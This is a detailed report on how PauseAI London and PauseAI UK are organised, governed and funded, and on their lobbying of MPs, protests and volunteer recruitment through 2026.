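# PauseAI London within PauseAI UK: organisers, structure and funding

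## How the London group fits into PauseAI UK and PauseAI Global

PauseAI campaigns for governments to halt the development of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until binding international safety rules are in place. Under the treaty it proposes, an international agency would decide when developers could safely go further. Its members, most of them volunteers, protest, write to politicians, hold talks and hand out leaflets. In its Federation Charter, which explains how the organisation works across borders, PauseAI (2026) says it is not against technology and does not want AI development to stop permanently.

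PauseAI's leaders are less attached to the pause itself than the name suggests. Maxime Fournes, chief executive of PauseAI Global, which coordinates the national groups, described the pause as a means to an end in the discussion under an appeal to funders, da Rui and Fournes (2026), *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. He mainly wants a large public that understands catastrophic risk, because such a public would help many sensible policies. But he thinks a movement needs one simple demand to unite around, and that a precise demand is also harder for outsiders to capture. Much of PauseAI's structure exists to keep local groups focused on that demand.

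PauseAI began in Utrecht in May 2023. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start it, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, and its first public action was a protest by a handful of people outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Meindertsma had also opened a server on Discord, an online chat service, and recruits who met there started groups in their own countries, often alone, with flyers or emails to politicians. Some groups folded when one or two people got busy or moved away. Others became national organisations, which PauseAI calls chapters. By May 2024 PauseAI could coordinate protests in thirteen countries, and by mid-2026 it counted more than fifteen national groups, with around two hundred people applying to volunteer each month.

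### London, the UK and Global

PauseAI London is the oldest and largest part of PauseAI UK, but it has no known organiser, web page or accounts of its own. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, has told people who want to get involved to sign up on the national website or subscribe to the events calendar, and has recommended the WhatsApp community for keeping in touch. He mentioned no separate way to join the London group. The London group and PauseAI UK are largely the same people, so volunteers at a London meeting deal with the national team.

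London would fit the Charter's definition of a Local Group, an informal gathering in a city or country. Within an established chapter, a Local Group can represent a town or region. The chapter's lead or Global's organising director must approve the group before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on the website. This requirement matters more for a new group in another British city, because the person who would approve the London group already runs it.

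PauseAI UK has much more to decide than the London group. Under PauseAI's guide to national groups, they are responsible for national strategy, national events, lobbying, media work and coaching local groups. PauseAI Global expects them to follow its theory of change and communication strategy, adapting both to local conditions. Volunteers run most national groups, but the guide lists the UK, France and the USA as exceptions.

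The legal form of PauseAI UK is less clear. An earlier version of PauseAI's *Legal information* listed a company called PauseAI UK Ltd, incorporated on 28 December 2023, with William Baird as director. CorpSignals' *Pauseai Uk Ltd*, a summary of the company's public filings, shows it was still active in mid-2026. The company is limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits, which means its members hold no shares but promise to pay a small sum if it fails. It has one director, who lives in New Zealand, and last reported £557 in current assets. More than three thousand other companies share its east London address.

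That is very little for an organisation that Miller says needs about £100,000 a year. The most likely explanation is that hardly any money passed through the company while Global paid the bills. It is harder to explain why the company's filings list Baird as the only director, when Miller has described a PauseAI UK board on which he sits with several others. Perhaps the board's members govern without being legal directors, or the working organisation now uses another legal body. Prospective donors may want to ask which body would receive their money and who its legal directors are.

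PauseAI Global is a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI. PauseAI's *Legal Information* gives its founding date as 13 February 2024, about seven weeks after the British company's. The foundation has charitable tax status in the Netherlands, and its unpaid board consists of Meindertsma (chairman), Michiel van den Ingh (treasurer) and Otto Barten (secretary). The current version of *Legal Information* no longer lists a British company.

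Paid staff make most of Global's decisions. According to PauseAI's description in March 2026, an executive team of Fournes, organising director Irina Tavera and communications director Jonathan Moody sets strategy and allocates resources. The board approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes, but stays out of daily business. An advisory council of experienced volunteers meets monthly, by invitation. Its members can argue with the executive team but are expected to accept its decisions.

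### From a division to a federation

Although the British company dates from 2023, PauseAI UK operated as a division of PauseAI Global until very recently. Global paid PauseAI UK's staff and other expenses, and the UK group did not seek its own donations. Under the federated model now in place, national chapters are separate legal bodies that raise their own money, while Global gives new chapters their first funding and coordinates work across countries. Global could pay PauseAI UK's costs only until the end of June 2026.

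Global's leadership changed at about the same time. Until late 2025, a group of around twenty people shaped its direction, with a different subset attending each meeting. In December 2025 a small professional team took over. Fournes, who had spent two years building PauseAI France unpaid, became chief executive, and Meindertsma moved to the board. The staff also moved decision-making from the Discord server to a written workspace, under a rule that a decision doesn't exist unless someone has written it down. PauseAI's website had listed Miller in the leadership team, alongside Fournes, but a copy of the page from March 2026 lists him among the national leaders.

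Chapters decide almost everything for themselves, within limits that Global sets. The argument for this federation is that a movement would be expensive to run and have no local roots if the centre controlled everything, but would lose coherence and be easy to take over if local groups did.

The new arrangement also changes what Global can do if it disagrees with London. Global pays some chapter directors in countries it considers strategically important, and Tavera manages them. Other chapter leads are volunteers or work for their own chapter, and Tavera has monthly meetings and regular check-ins with them. It is much harder for Global to instruct a British director paid by British donors. Global still has a set of rules and, most importantly, the PauseAI name.

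### What Global can use to hold a chapter to the line

PauseAI's groups are organised under the Federation Charter, version 1.0 of which is dated 26 March 2026. It sorts groups by maturity and offers more support to those that accept more responsibility. To become a chapter, a national group must also sign a memorandum of understanding with Global and agree to monthly targets. For a chapter with more than fifty active members, these include at least twenty new sign-ups, twenty signatures on PauseAI's statement, a social event and a campaign action. The chapter should also hold a public protest every quarter. PauseAI presents the figures as goals and accepts that some chapters will miss them. But if a chapter falls short for three months without explanation, Tavera contacts it, and the chapter may revert to being an informal community.

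Alongside the Charter, every chapter adopts the same founding documents: core values, a mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and a code of conduct. Chapters may add to these documents but not contradict them. Every member signs the code of conduct, so it also binds individuals. PauseAI applies it to events, online platforms and community forums, and sends complaints to a designated safeguarding contact. The code also asks members to criticise ideas rather than people, a rule that is important in the dispute with PauseAI US.

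Global can enforce these documents by revoking a chapter's brand licence, the agreement that lets it use the PauseAI name. Losing the name would hurt PauseAI UK more than most chapters, because Miller's plan for growth relies on people who become worried about AI searching for a group and finding one called PauseAI.

Global is meant to enforce the licence by controlling the shared domains, social media channels and tools, which it could withdraw from a chapter that broke the rules. This arrangement was unfinished in mid-2026. It may also give Global less power in Britain than elsewhere, because PauseAI UK has built its own platform for coordinating volunteers. Da Rui and Fournes write that Global is considering the platform for the whole federation. If Global adopts it, Global will rely on a tool built by a chapter whose access to shared tools it is supposed to control.

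The rules for press requests were also partly unclear. Local groups pass regional media requests to their national chapter, and important or national requests go on to Moody. Yet under the guide to national groups, each chapter's communications lead is the main contact for the national press, in coordination with Moody. In the LessWrong discussion of da Rui and Fournes's appeal, Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads PauseAI Germany, said that in practice a local group with a big enough request contacts him, and he contacts Global. He conceded that the federation's rules did not yet state everything relevant.

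Such rules do not guarantee that speakers will deliver the message. In the same discussion, a participant in the February 2026 London march complained that PauseAI's own speaker had not mentioned extinction.

### Two cases a London volunteer might meet

Suppose a reporter on a national newspaper messages a London volunteer at noon, wanting a comment by five. The volunteer should pass the request to PauseAI UK rather than answer for PauseAI. If that takes half an hour, PauseAI UK takes another hour to decide that this is national press and send it to Moody, and Moody replies two hours later, the spokesperson has ninety minutes left to comment. The London and national teams overlap heavily, so the first hand-off may only take a message to someone the volunteer already knows. The delay is more likely to come between PauseAI UK and Global, where PauseAI's own instructions also differ about who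 handles the request.

The obvious risk is that the volunteer, trying to be helpful, just answers. Global's worry is reasonable. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated, again in a comment under da Rui and Fournes's appeal, that about half of the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. A quotation from one of them could easily make PauseAI look like a general anti-AI group.

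If the same volunteer wanted London to campaign for a permanent ban on advanced AI, the Charter would explicitly rule it out. Demanding that Britain pause alone would also conflict with PauseAI's position, which is to seek a treaty that binds everyone. The volunteer could still propose a campaign to run alongside the call for a pause, as PauseAI UK did when it began campaigning for a law on AI developers' liability.

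If a separate local group campaigned for a permanent ban anyway, PauseAI UK or Tavera could refuse it resources and a place on the website. If PauseAI UK itself took up the campaign, Global's last resort would be the licence. The volunteer could also try to change the position through Miller or the advisory council, but the executive team would decide. Anyone may campaign for a permanent ban under another name.

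### Why PauseAI US stands apart

These structures do not govern PauseAI US, a non-profit corporation that registered in California on 24 January 2024, three weeks before the Dutch foundation existed. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) names Holly Elmore as its founder and executive director. PauseAI US raises its own money, and one staff member said it had three people on its payroll. Its collaboration with the other chapters is informal.

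The two organisations want much the same thing. PauseAI US also advocates an international treaty, though it expects to have most of its effect by shifting what people consider politically possible, which would make milder safety measures easier to pass. They differ over how to treat people who work at AI companies. Elmore condemns them publicly and by name because she believes that building this technology is a personal moral wrong. Her colleague Alvaro Cuba defended this in the discussion of da Rui and Fournes's appeal, saying that people who join AI companies otherwise hear mostly praise.

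In a single note near the top of their appeal, Da Rui and Fournes called PauseAI US a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach. Dave Kasten, a commenter on LessWrong and the EA Forum, objected that nobody can evaluate PauseAI Global without understanding what PauseAI US does, and that an organisation asking for money should describe how the two grew up together. Kasten is not neutral, having been a target of Elmore's criticism, and says that both organisations refused requests to stand up against it. But the objection doesn't depend on that grievance, because as late as March 2026 PauseAI's own website listed Elmore among its national leaders and gave PauseAI US as its example of a national organisation in a network that Global coordinates.

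The first reply on Global's behalf said in general terms that the post was only a high-level overview, that there had been a lot to cover, and that Global wanted to take care over how it represented other organisations. Kasten said this read like an attempt to manage the complaint. Global's side then explained that the shared history was not central to an overview of Global, and that adding PauseAI US to a long post would blur a distinction people already find confusing. Global promised a fuller answer later. Some days later, another comment left the matter to Fournes, who was on leave and knew the history better.

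By early September 2026, Global had gone further than its note. The LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* (2026) reports that Fournes emailed supporters to say PauseAI no longer endorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US. The stated reason was that attacking people's character conflicts with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence. Several commenters who did not much like Elmore's style still found this reasoning poor, because they saw judging someone's character as very different from violence. Others thought the break was overdue. One commenter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed PauseAI approved of Elmore's approach, and said they had heard similar thoughts from quite a few people.

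That is anecdotal, but it is the most direct evidence of the harm the shared name does in Britain. Elmore has no authority over anyone in London, and a volunteer or donor there can reasonably judge PauseAI UK on its own conduct. Kasten's point about Global is stronger. The email distanced the organisations from each other but did not give the history Kasten had asked for, and it left the American group with the name. Global's strongest sanction over its chapters is the power to take the name away, which seems never to have applied to the American group, the organisation Global most wanted to disown.

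## Who does the work: director, board and volunteers

PauseAI UK began with a two-person protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in May 2023. Alistair Stewart organised it and Joseph Miller was the only other person there, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), an article in a local London newspaper. PauseAI had announced four more London protests by the middle of July.

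Stewart also hosted online sessions roughly once a month where supporters emailed their MPs together. PauseAI advertised one to supporters in London, and six people attended. PauseAI UK advertised another to supporters across the country, in nearly the same words, and five attended.

Before joining PauseAI, Miller studied mathematics, worked as a software engineer, and in 2021 created an early text-to-image website that gained more than a million users within six months. According to a PauseAI UK fundraising page, he has done over four years of research in technical AI safety. He is doing a PhD in the subject at Oxford. In October 2024 he led a PauseAI volunteer team that used surveys and data analysis to find out what people think about AI risk and what might convince them.

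From about spring 2025, Miller spent most of his time on PauseAI UK, which he was running largely by himself. He says he volunteered for two and a half years before anyone paid him to run it, so his pay probably started around November 2025. Late that year, PauseAI advertised on its website for a UK director, who would have a twelve-month contract and report to Global's organising director. It isn't clear whether Miller got the job through this advert, but he was using the title by the end of November.

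The vacancy covers a lot of work for one person: planning national campaigns, recruiting members, training the leaders of groups outside London, meeting politicians, organising events and speaking to the press. Miller has been doing this alongside a PhD. He blames the poor turnout at a protest in February 2025 on being busy and putting far less work into organising it.

Matilda da Rui has since joined as deputy director, and PauseAI listed both da Rui and Miller as hosts of the February 2026 London march. Da Rui had spent three years in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and more than ten years in entrepreneurial work. How the two divide the job is not public. It would be worth asking, because PauseAI UK would cope much better without Miller if his deputy could run a campaign alone.

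### The board

In mid-2026 Miller listed four board members, and there is no sign of a change since:

- Joseph Miller, the director
- David Wood, an author who chairs the London Futurists, a discussion group on future technology
- Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI
- Jonathan Bostock, an alignment researcher at Arcadia Impact

All four are long-standing PauseAI members, and Miller says he is the only one who has ever received money for PauseAI work. He trusts the board to represent the people PauseAI speaks for, and relies on it to vet donations.

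The director therefore sits on the board that oversees him. This matters little for most decisions, since the other three members can outvote him, but it is awkward if they need to discuss his pay or performance. Meindertsma has a different conflict of interest because he also chairs Global's board.

If Global threatened to take the PauseAI name away from PauseAI UK, and Miller and Meindertsma both stood aside, Wood and Bostock would have to agree with each other, as nobody else could break a tie. If neither stood aside, half the votes would belong to people with a formal role on one side of the dispute. When Miller listed the members, he didn't say who appoints them, how long they serve or when they must stand aside. A fifth member from outside PauseAI would make the board more independent but would fit badly with Miller's idea of a board drawn from the membership.

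### Twenty organisers and a target of 10,000

Miller estimates that about 20 volunteers spend more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, not counting time at events. Perhaps 100 will fairly reliably take part in an event or activity when prompted. At three hours each, the 20 volunteers would contribute 60 hours a month, a bit over a third of a full-time job. Some surely do much more, but it's still a small workforce for a national campaign.

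PauseAI UK aims to have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, whom Miller defines as people who give five hours a month, including time at events. *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026), his review of the group's work, describes a lobby with 20 volunteers in every MP's constituency, ready to send emails and attend meetings, though covering all 650 constituencies would take 13,000. When a commenter asked how realistic the target was, Miller estimated the chance of reaching it before transformative AI at 20% with current staff and funding, and around 50% with ten staff. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.

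Neither of Miller's current figures uses that definition, so it is uncertain how far PauseAI UK is from its target. It would have to double between six and seven times if it started from 100 people, or about nine times if it started from 20. If the number of volunteers doubled every seven months, Miller's very rough figure for the growth of protests, it would reach 10,000 in four to five years, in 2030 or 2031. Miller prefers to measure the time in AI progress rather than years, because he expects growth to depend on what AI can do.

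That belief makes the effect he expects from more staff harder to judge. If people join because of AI progress, they should come whether or not PauseAI UK hires anyone. But Miller also says that attendance at protests has always depended strongly on the work put into organising them, which suggests that worried people mostly stay at home unless somebody organises them. It seems plausible to me that more staff would get more of them active, but the exact odds are guesses Miller made while raising money for salaries.

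Even with ten staff, each would have 1,000 volunteers to look after, so volunteers would have to do most of the recruiting and training themselves.

### From signing up to organising

After signing up, a newcomer can join an onboarding session, online or locally. PauseAI suggests tasks for people with anything from five minutes to five days a week. PauseAI UK also holds a monthly online meeting open to people with no experience. At it, Miller and da Rui explain what they have been working on and where they need help, and then local groups give updates.

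People who sign up and wait for an invitation may not hear much. Miller said the team chooses by hand whom to invite. For a local social event, it generally invites people who have already been to one in that area. For a protest or another big event, it invites anyone who has ever attended a PauseAI UK event. People who join the WhatsApp community but none of its chats get only occasional announcements, and Miller wasn't sure what happened when someone followed the events calendar. Newcomers are therefore more likely to be invited to later events if they attend one early on, even if it isn't the one they care about most.

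A PauseAI UK event might be a talk in a pub. At *Just Don't Build AGI*, in London's Docklands, Miller spoke for 45 minutes about the dangers of superhuman AI and PauseAI's plans, and everyone could stay for drinks afterwards. The event page lists 48 attendees. Miller thinks social events matter because a sense of community keeps people involved for months and years.

In 2026, PauseAI UK launched an online platform called Catalyse, which offers volunteers a choice of actions and a path towards bigger projects. Volunteers can also start their own projects there and recruit others to help. This should spare staff some of the work of finding a task for each new person. The risk is that volunteers complete a few easy tasks and never meet anyone.

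PauseCon is PauseAI's training conference for people ready to organise. London hosted the first one in June 2025. PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* advertised training in community building, social media and digital organising, and participants also handed out flyers and recruited for the London group. The conference returned to London on 5–7 September 2026, with workshops on running local groups, planning campaigns and explaining catastrophic risk. According to PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026*, participants would also practise canvassing, and the conference and accommodation were free. *PauseCon London 26 applications now open*, an announcement on LessWrong, asked for volunteers willing to commit significant time.

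The registration site lists 96 attendees for 2025, but Miller's review gives a figure of around 60 volunteers. The site may count people who registered and didn't come, or who came for only part of the conference. It lists 107 for 2026, and if the same proportion took part, there were about 67, close to the 70 for whom PauseAI had beds. Many of them will have come from abroad, so each conference probably trains a few dozen British organisers at most. But a few people can be enough to start a group, as when people who had been at the Brussels PauseCon in February 2026 founded PauseAI Belgium within weeks.

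### How a local group starts

PauseAI UK launches a local group when a city has enough enthusiastic volunteers. It assigns each group three main jobs: giving a standard talk on AI risk to different audiences, lobbying local politicians, and advertising protests and helping people travel to them. A new group therefore doesn't have to invent a programme, and different volunteers can give the same talk.

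Oxford shows how much the early stages can depend on the director. OxTalks' *PauseAI Oxford*, a page on the university's events site, lists Miller as organiser, host and speaker for "Why AI Will Cause Human Extinction", a talk on 13 November 2025 in the bar of his own college, Reuben. Two weeks later he gave a more practical talk there, followed by drinks. OxTalks' *How to Pause AI Development* describes this as PauseAI Oxford's second meeting and lists it as open only to members of the university.

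By about March 2026, local people were taking over. They arranged a small meeting in a Quaker meeting house for anyone who might help organise a joint Oxford chapter of PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a campaign group focused on AI's present harms. PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug* advertised tea, snacks and national organisers from both campaigns, and had four sign-ups. It isn't clear whether a lasting group resulted. A shared group would have to decide which campaign's demands to put first. Miller avoided that question at the London march by giving PauseAI its own demands and sign-up page.

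PauseAI Germany relies less on its leaders for this work. Once a possible local leader emerges, a full-time volunteer in charge of local groups plans the first event with people in that city, travels there, and helps with flyers and online publicity. The new group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter tracks its progress against targets. If a local leader leaves, the national chapter tries to keep the group going. It also suggests meeting topics, but groups often try their own ideas, and other groups can copy what works.

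Britain already has the monthly call, and Catalyse could supply the activities. The German role most worth copying is that of a volunteer who works only on local groups. Miller was able to start a group in Oxford because he was studying there, but he can't do the same in every city.

### The surge of September 2026

PauseAI UK suddenly had a surplus of recruits in September 2026. Foot reported on 18 September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Miller said that growth had been fairly steady for three years, and then within a week huge numbers of people joined for the first time.

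Foot didn't say what signing up involved, where the figure came from, or whether it covered only Britain. It is very unlikely that all these people offered to volunteer, because PauseAI's whole federation had been receiving around 200 volunteer applications a month. At that rate, even 20,000 would take more than eight years. Most of them probably did something easier, such as joining a mailing list or signing a petition.

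Even if only 1% of 20,000 sign-ups became regular participants, PauseAI UK would gain 200, tripling its previous total. But those 200 would be hard to find. A ten-minute call to each of the 20,000 would take more than 3,300 hours. Calling only the keenest 1,000 would take about 167 hours, or nearly three months at the 60 hours a month that Miller's figures imply as a minimum.

Most of the newcomers also missed the training at PauseCon, because applications had closed in August and the event had ended on 7 September. But London had just hosted dozens of newly trained organisers who could help welcome them.

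PauseAI UK does not appear to have published how many of the newcomers became active, or to have announced new staff or London groups since. Hiring may have lagged behind. In late November, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still described grassroots groups as very underfunded and warned that moving money and turning it into results take time. A useful measure of PauseAI UK's progress would be how many of the people who signed up in September have since come to an event, and how many came back for another.

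## How campaigns are run: petitions, MPs and protests

Emailing a politician is one of the easiest things PauseAI asks of its supporters. PauseAI Global offers an Email Builder, a web app that helps people write the message, and a campaigning tool called Activoice. Twelve national chapters ran a joint campaign around the AI summit in India in February 2026, but it is unclear how many people in Britain took part or whether any politician acted on it. Mass emailing started small in Britain, with Alistair Stewart's online sessions.

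PauseAI UK does not appear to have run a large petition of its own. On Parliament's petitions website, petitions get a reply from the government at 10,000 signatures and become eligible for debate at 100,000. Both thresholds are high for a group with about 100 reliable participants. Many PauseAI members instead signed a statement by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. It had 108,738 signatures by November 2025, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. The London PauseCon in June 2025 helped inspire a petition in Germany, which PauseAI's chapter there got 150 professors to sign.

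Miller would rather constituents met their MPs, preferably in person and with as many other members as possible. His model is the American sugar lobby, whose supporters once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks. PauseAI UK can't do anything like that with about 20 organisers. Its work in Parliament has relied on a few sympathetic politicians, and the national team seems to have started nearly all of it.

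### From an open letter to an amendment

In August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, to Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. The letter criticised the company for violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI developers. According to *One Year of PauseAI UK*, the TIME article that broke the story established that Google DeepMind had not given the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release.

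A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may not have caused the change, since Google may have planned to give access anyway, or the institute may have pressed for it in private. A donor could check by looking for evidence of what Google intended before August, or by asking someone at the institute. The letter did give PauseAI UK a list of politicians willing to put their names to its criticism, and several of the MPs on it spoke in a debate four months later.

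In October, PauseAI UK screened a documentary in Parliament about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed. Miller spoke beforehand about the fight between the bill's supporters and the AI industry's lobbyists. The British government had delayed its own AI bill, and PauseAI UK wanted to show politicians what such a bill might contain and what opposition to expect. PauseAI reported that "PauseAI volunteers and MPs" had attended. The film's director, Michaël Trazzi, later asked Miller in public how many MPs had come. Miller thought two had, along with one member of the House of Lords and four or five parliamentary staff.

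The debate took place in December in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can raise a subject and get a minister's reply but cannot change the law. PauseAI UK proposed the debate, helped organise it, wrote a memo that went to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. When Trazzi asked how Miller knew this had strengthened PauseAI UK's position, Miller named three MPs who he believed had used its notes: Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam. Lake belongs to Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, and the other two won their seats as independents, so none of them could deliver the government's votes.

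Mohamed was the most useful contact. PauseAI UK had proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect important services from cyberattacks, and had sent written evidence to the committee examining it. One proposal would create a way to tell the AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways. Miller considered this cheap and potentially useful. Mohamed formally submitted one of PauseAI UK's amendments for consideration and asked the team for ideas when he had a chance to question ministers. Lake did not submit the amendment but stayed in touch.

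Miller was still asking other MPs to co-sign Mohamed's amendment when he gave this account, so it doesn't cover the outcome. Any MP can table an amendment, and most that come from outside the government fail. The bill's page on Parliament's website would show whether MPs debated the amendment, voted on it or dropped it. Hansard, the official record of debates, would show how much of PauseAI UK's drafting was used in the December speeches.

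Of the more than 60 signatories, three MPs probably used PauseAI UK's notes and one tabled its text. That is a modest result, but a very small team achieved it in less than a year, and ministers have to deal with an amendment in a way they don't with a letter. The campaign's weakness is that it depends so heavily on Mohamed.

In spring 2026, PauseAI UK also launched a campaign for an AI Liability Bill, which would make developers more responsible for harm their systems cause. Miller called it the most useful law Britain could realistically pass in the short term, and the team began assembling a coalition of organisations to support it. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, cites a House of Commons Library paper of 14 October 2026 which found that Britain still had no specific law regulating AI. A parliamentary committee on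 human rights had also called for an AI law and an independent regulator, but nothing links that call to PauseAI UK.

### Organising a protest

PauseAI's early London protests were linked to upcoming international meetings on AI. On 29 June 2023, volunteers gathered at the government's Office for AI. According to PauseAI, they wanted Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to pause AI development in Britain before the country hosted the first AI safety summit that autumn. They argued that a national pause would make a global one more likely, though PauseAI no longer asks any country to pause alone. Two weeks later they protested outside the Foreign Office, and PauseAI (2023) addressed the demand for a global pause to the United Nations Security Council, which was about to discuss AI. In October, London was one of seven cities in an international day of protest. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest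 ever* advertised a gathering in Parliament Square, followed by drinks.

PauseAI UK has since found that holding a conference first is a better way to fill a protest. Miller says people are much easier to sign up for a conference or a talk, and the organisers can ask them to register for the protest at the same time. They did this in June 2025, with PauseCon London and a protest outside Google DeepMind. Trazzi put the turnout at about 75, from more than 100 sign-ups.

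This method makes it harder to measure support in London. The roughly 60 volunteers at PauseCon came from around the world, so if most of them went on to the protest, they could have made up more than half the crowd.

The march through King's Cross on 28 February 2026 needed more planning because PauseAI UK shared it with other groups. The main partner was Pull the Plug, then a few months old. Its two founders were Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, also took part, and Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) lists Mad Youth Organise as another partner.

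PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug had separate sign-up pages and demands. PauseAI UK wanted the chief executive of every AI company to say publicly that they would support a pause if every other company and country also paused and independent auditors verified this. Hassabis had already said he would support one, so PauseAI UK was mainly targeting the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Pull the Plug used its *March Against The Machines* to ask the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions.

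The groups also seem to have disagreed slightly about what to call the event. One copy of PauseAI UK's page, with 24 sign-ups, uses Pull the Plug's title, "March Against the Machines". Another, with 92 sign-ups, is headed "AI Safety March". If the copy with fewer sign-ups is older, PauseAI UK switched to a title closer to its own cause. The two sign-up pages also gave different starting addresses, 207 and 221 Pentonville Road.

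PauseAI UK liaised with the police and promised a legal, nonviolent march suitable for families. The march began at noon outside OpenAI's office and passed the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. At each stop, a host warmed up the crowd and introduced the speakers. PauseAI Global supplied some of them, including Maxime Fournes and Irina Tavera. The day ended with an assembly at a church in Queen Square, where people discussed their fears about AI in small groups over free food and hot drinks. It isn't public who paid for what or who ran each part. Pull the Plug and Assemble probably led the assembly, since it fits their aims much better than PauseAI's.

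*‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Transformer's independent report of the march, shows that sharing the event brought PauseAI a wider range of marchers but less focus on its own concerns. Artists, environmental campaigners and people with no interest in AI company news all came. But one guest speaker talked about corporate power and barely mentioned AI, and many marchers were most worried about data centres and water. Transformer also reports that PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, while a complaint on LessWrong said its speaker had not mentioned extinction. These accounts could both be right, since PauseAI had more than one speaker and Tavera gave an early speech on autonomous weapons.

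The march got coverage in *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Independent* and *MIT Technology Review*. That is probably its clearest result so far.

### How many people came

PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 marchers, and Pull the Plug reported 500. Both could be roughly correct. Transformer explains that 300 was the estimated peak, while Pull the Plug counted everyone who came during the day, including to the assembly. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of marching with "thousands" of others, which was almost certainly wrong.

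Miller admits that his own figure is highly uncertain, because the crowd had become too large to see all at once.

Miller has claimed that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests doubles about every seven months. Trazzi, who thinks highly of Miller and wants PauseAI UK to get funding, objected that the February figure included Pull the Plug's supporters. Miller himself had written that the two groups came in equal numbers, which would mean about 150 for PauseAI. Trazzi also pointed out that turnout had been flat between November 2023 and May 2024 and surprisingly low in February 2025. He gave the attendance figures as roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150, and did not think they clearly showed exponential growth.

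The series is a bit rough itself, since it has four numbers while Trazzi's comment discusses five protests, and he warned that he had written the comment quickly. But the first and last numbers are enough to see how much the dispute matters. Growth from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026 means a doubling every 6.9 months, which is Miller's figure. If the last number is 150 instead, the doubling time is 9.3 months. Over three years, a crowd would grow about 37-fold at the faster rate and 15-fold at the slower one.

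Miller accepted most of this. He said he had not meant seven months to be precise, and agreed that including a joint march overstated the trend. He dismissed February 2025 as an anomaly. But he thought 150 was too low, because many people had come for both groups and PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug. He added that sign-ups, which were for PauseAI alone, showed a similar trend. I think Miller is right that the protests were getting bigger, but Trazzi is right to question the seven-month figure, because a handful of rough counts cannot establish a rate.

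The rate also affects how plausible Miller's larger hopes are. In one of his scenarios, an AI disaster short of extinction leads a million people to march in Westminster, and the prime minister opens negotiations for a pause. Trazzi calculated that steady doubling would produce a protest of only about 10,000 people by early 2029, so the disaster would have to increase turnout a hundredfold. He put the chance of the whole scenario at 0.5%, by multiplying a 50% chance that the doubling continues, a 10% chance of a big enough disaster and a 10% chance that the government acts.

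Miller replied that the last two were not independent, because a government would be much more likely to act after a disaster. He put the chance of the disaster at 30% and called the government's response to it fairly likely. If "fairly likely" means 50%, the total rises to 7.5%, fifteen times Trazzi's estimate. Neither has much evidence for these estimates. Trazzi also noted that such a march might happen without PauseAI UK.

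### Downing Street in the autumn

PauseAI UK's next goal was a protest at least twice the size of the February march, again alongside a conference. About 75 people came from just over 100 sign-ups in June 2025, and perhaps 150 from PauseAI's 227 sign-ups in February. If turnout is again between two thirds and three quarters, a crowd of 600 would need roughly 800 to 900 sign-ups. Fewer might be enough, since some people come without registering.

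The protest that followed PauseCon in September 2026 was a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes how Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who had put her degree at Leicester on hold, helped organise an emergency protest calling on the government to act. This was almost certainly the demonstration that Foot reported outside Downing Street on Tuesday 15 September. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to the Wednesday, but Foot's newspaper interviewed Miller there, so I trust Foot's date more.

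The protest shows what PauseAI UK can do at short notice. A volunteer did part of the organising, and dozens of trained activists had met in London the week before. There seems to be no reliable crowd figure. On the same day, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union congress in Brighton that the government needed to heed warnings from people developing AI. She was responding to the same news, and there is no reason to think the protest prompted her.

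The larger march took place on Saturday 21 November. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report from London by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, confirms that PauseAI organised it and that people walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Speakers asked the government for stricter rules. The agency says only that hundreds came, while CiudadCCS gives about 1,000 and names PauseAI UK as the organiser. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, also gives about 1,000 and, in the same passage, says PauseAI described the rally as its largest. The higher figure may therefore have come from the organisers.

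The crowd grew from 300 to 1,000 in the 8.7 months between the marches. That is about 1.74 doublings, so the doubling time since February is about five months. The table also shows the result if "hundreds" meant 600, a number chosen only for illustration.

| People in February | Doubling time if 600 came in November | Doubling time if 1,000 came in November |
|---|---:|---:|
| 150, Trazzi's estimate for PauseAI alone | 4.4 months | 3.2 months |
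| 300, the estimated peak | about 9 months | about 5 months |
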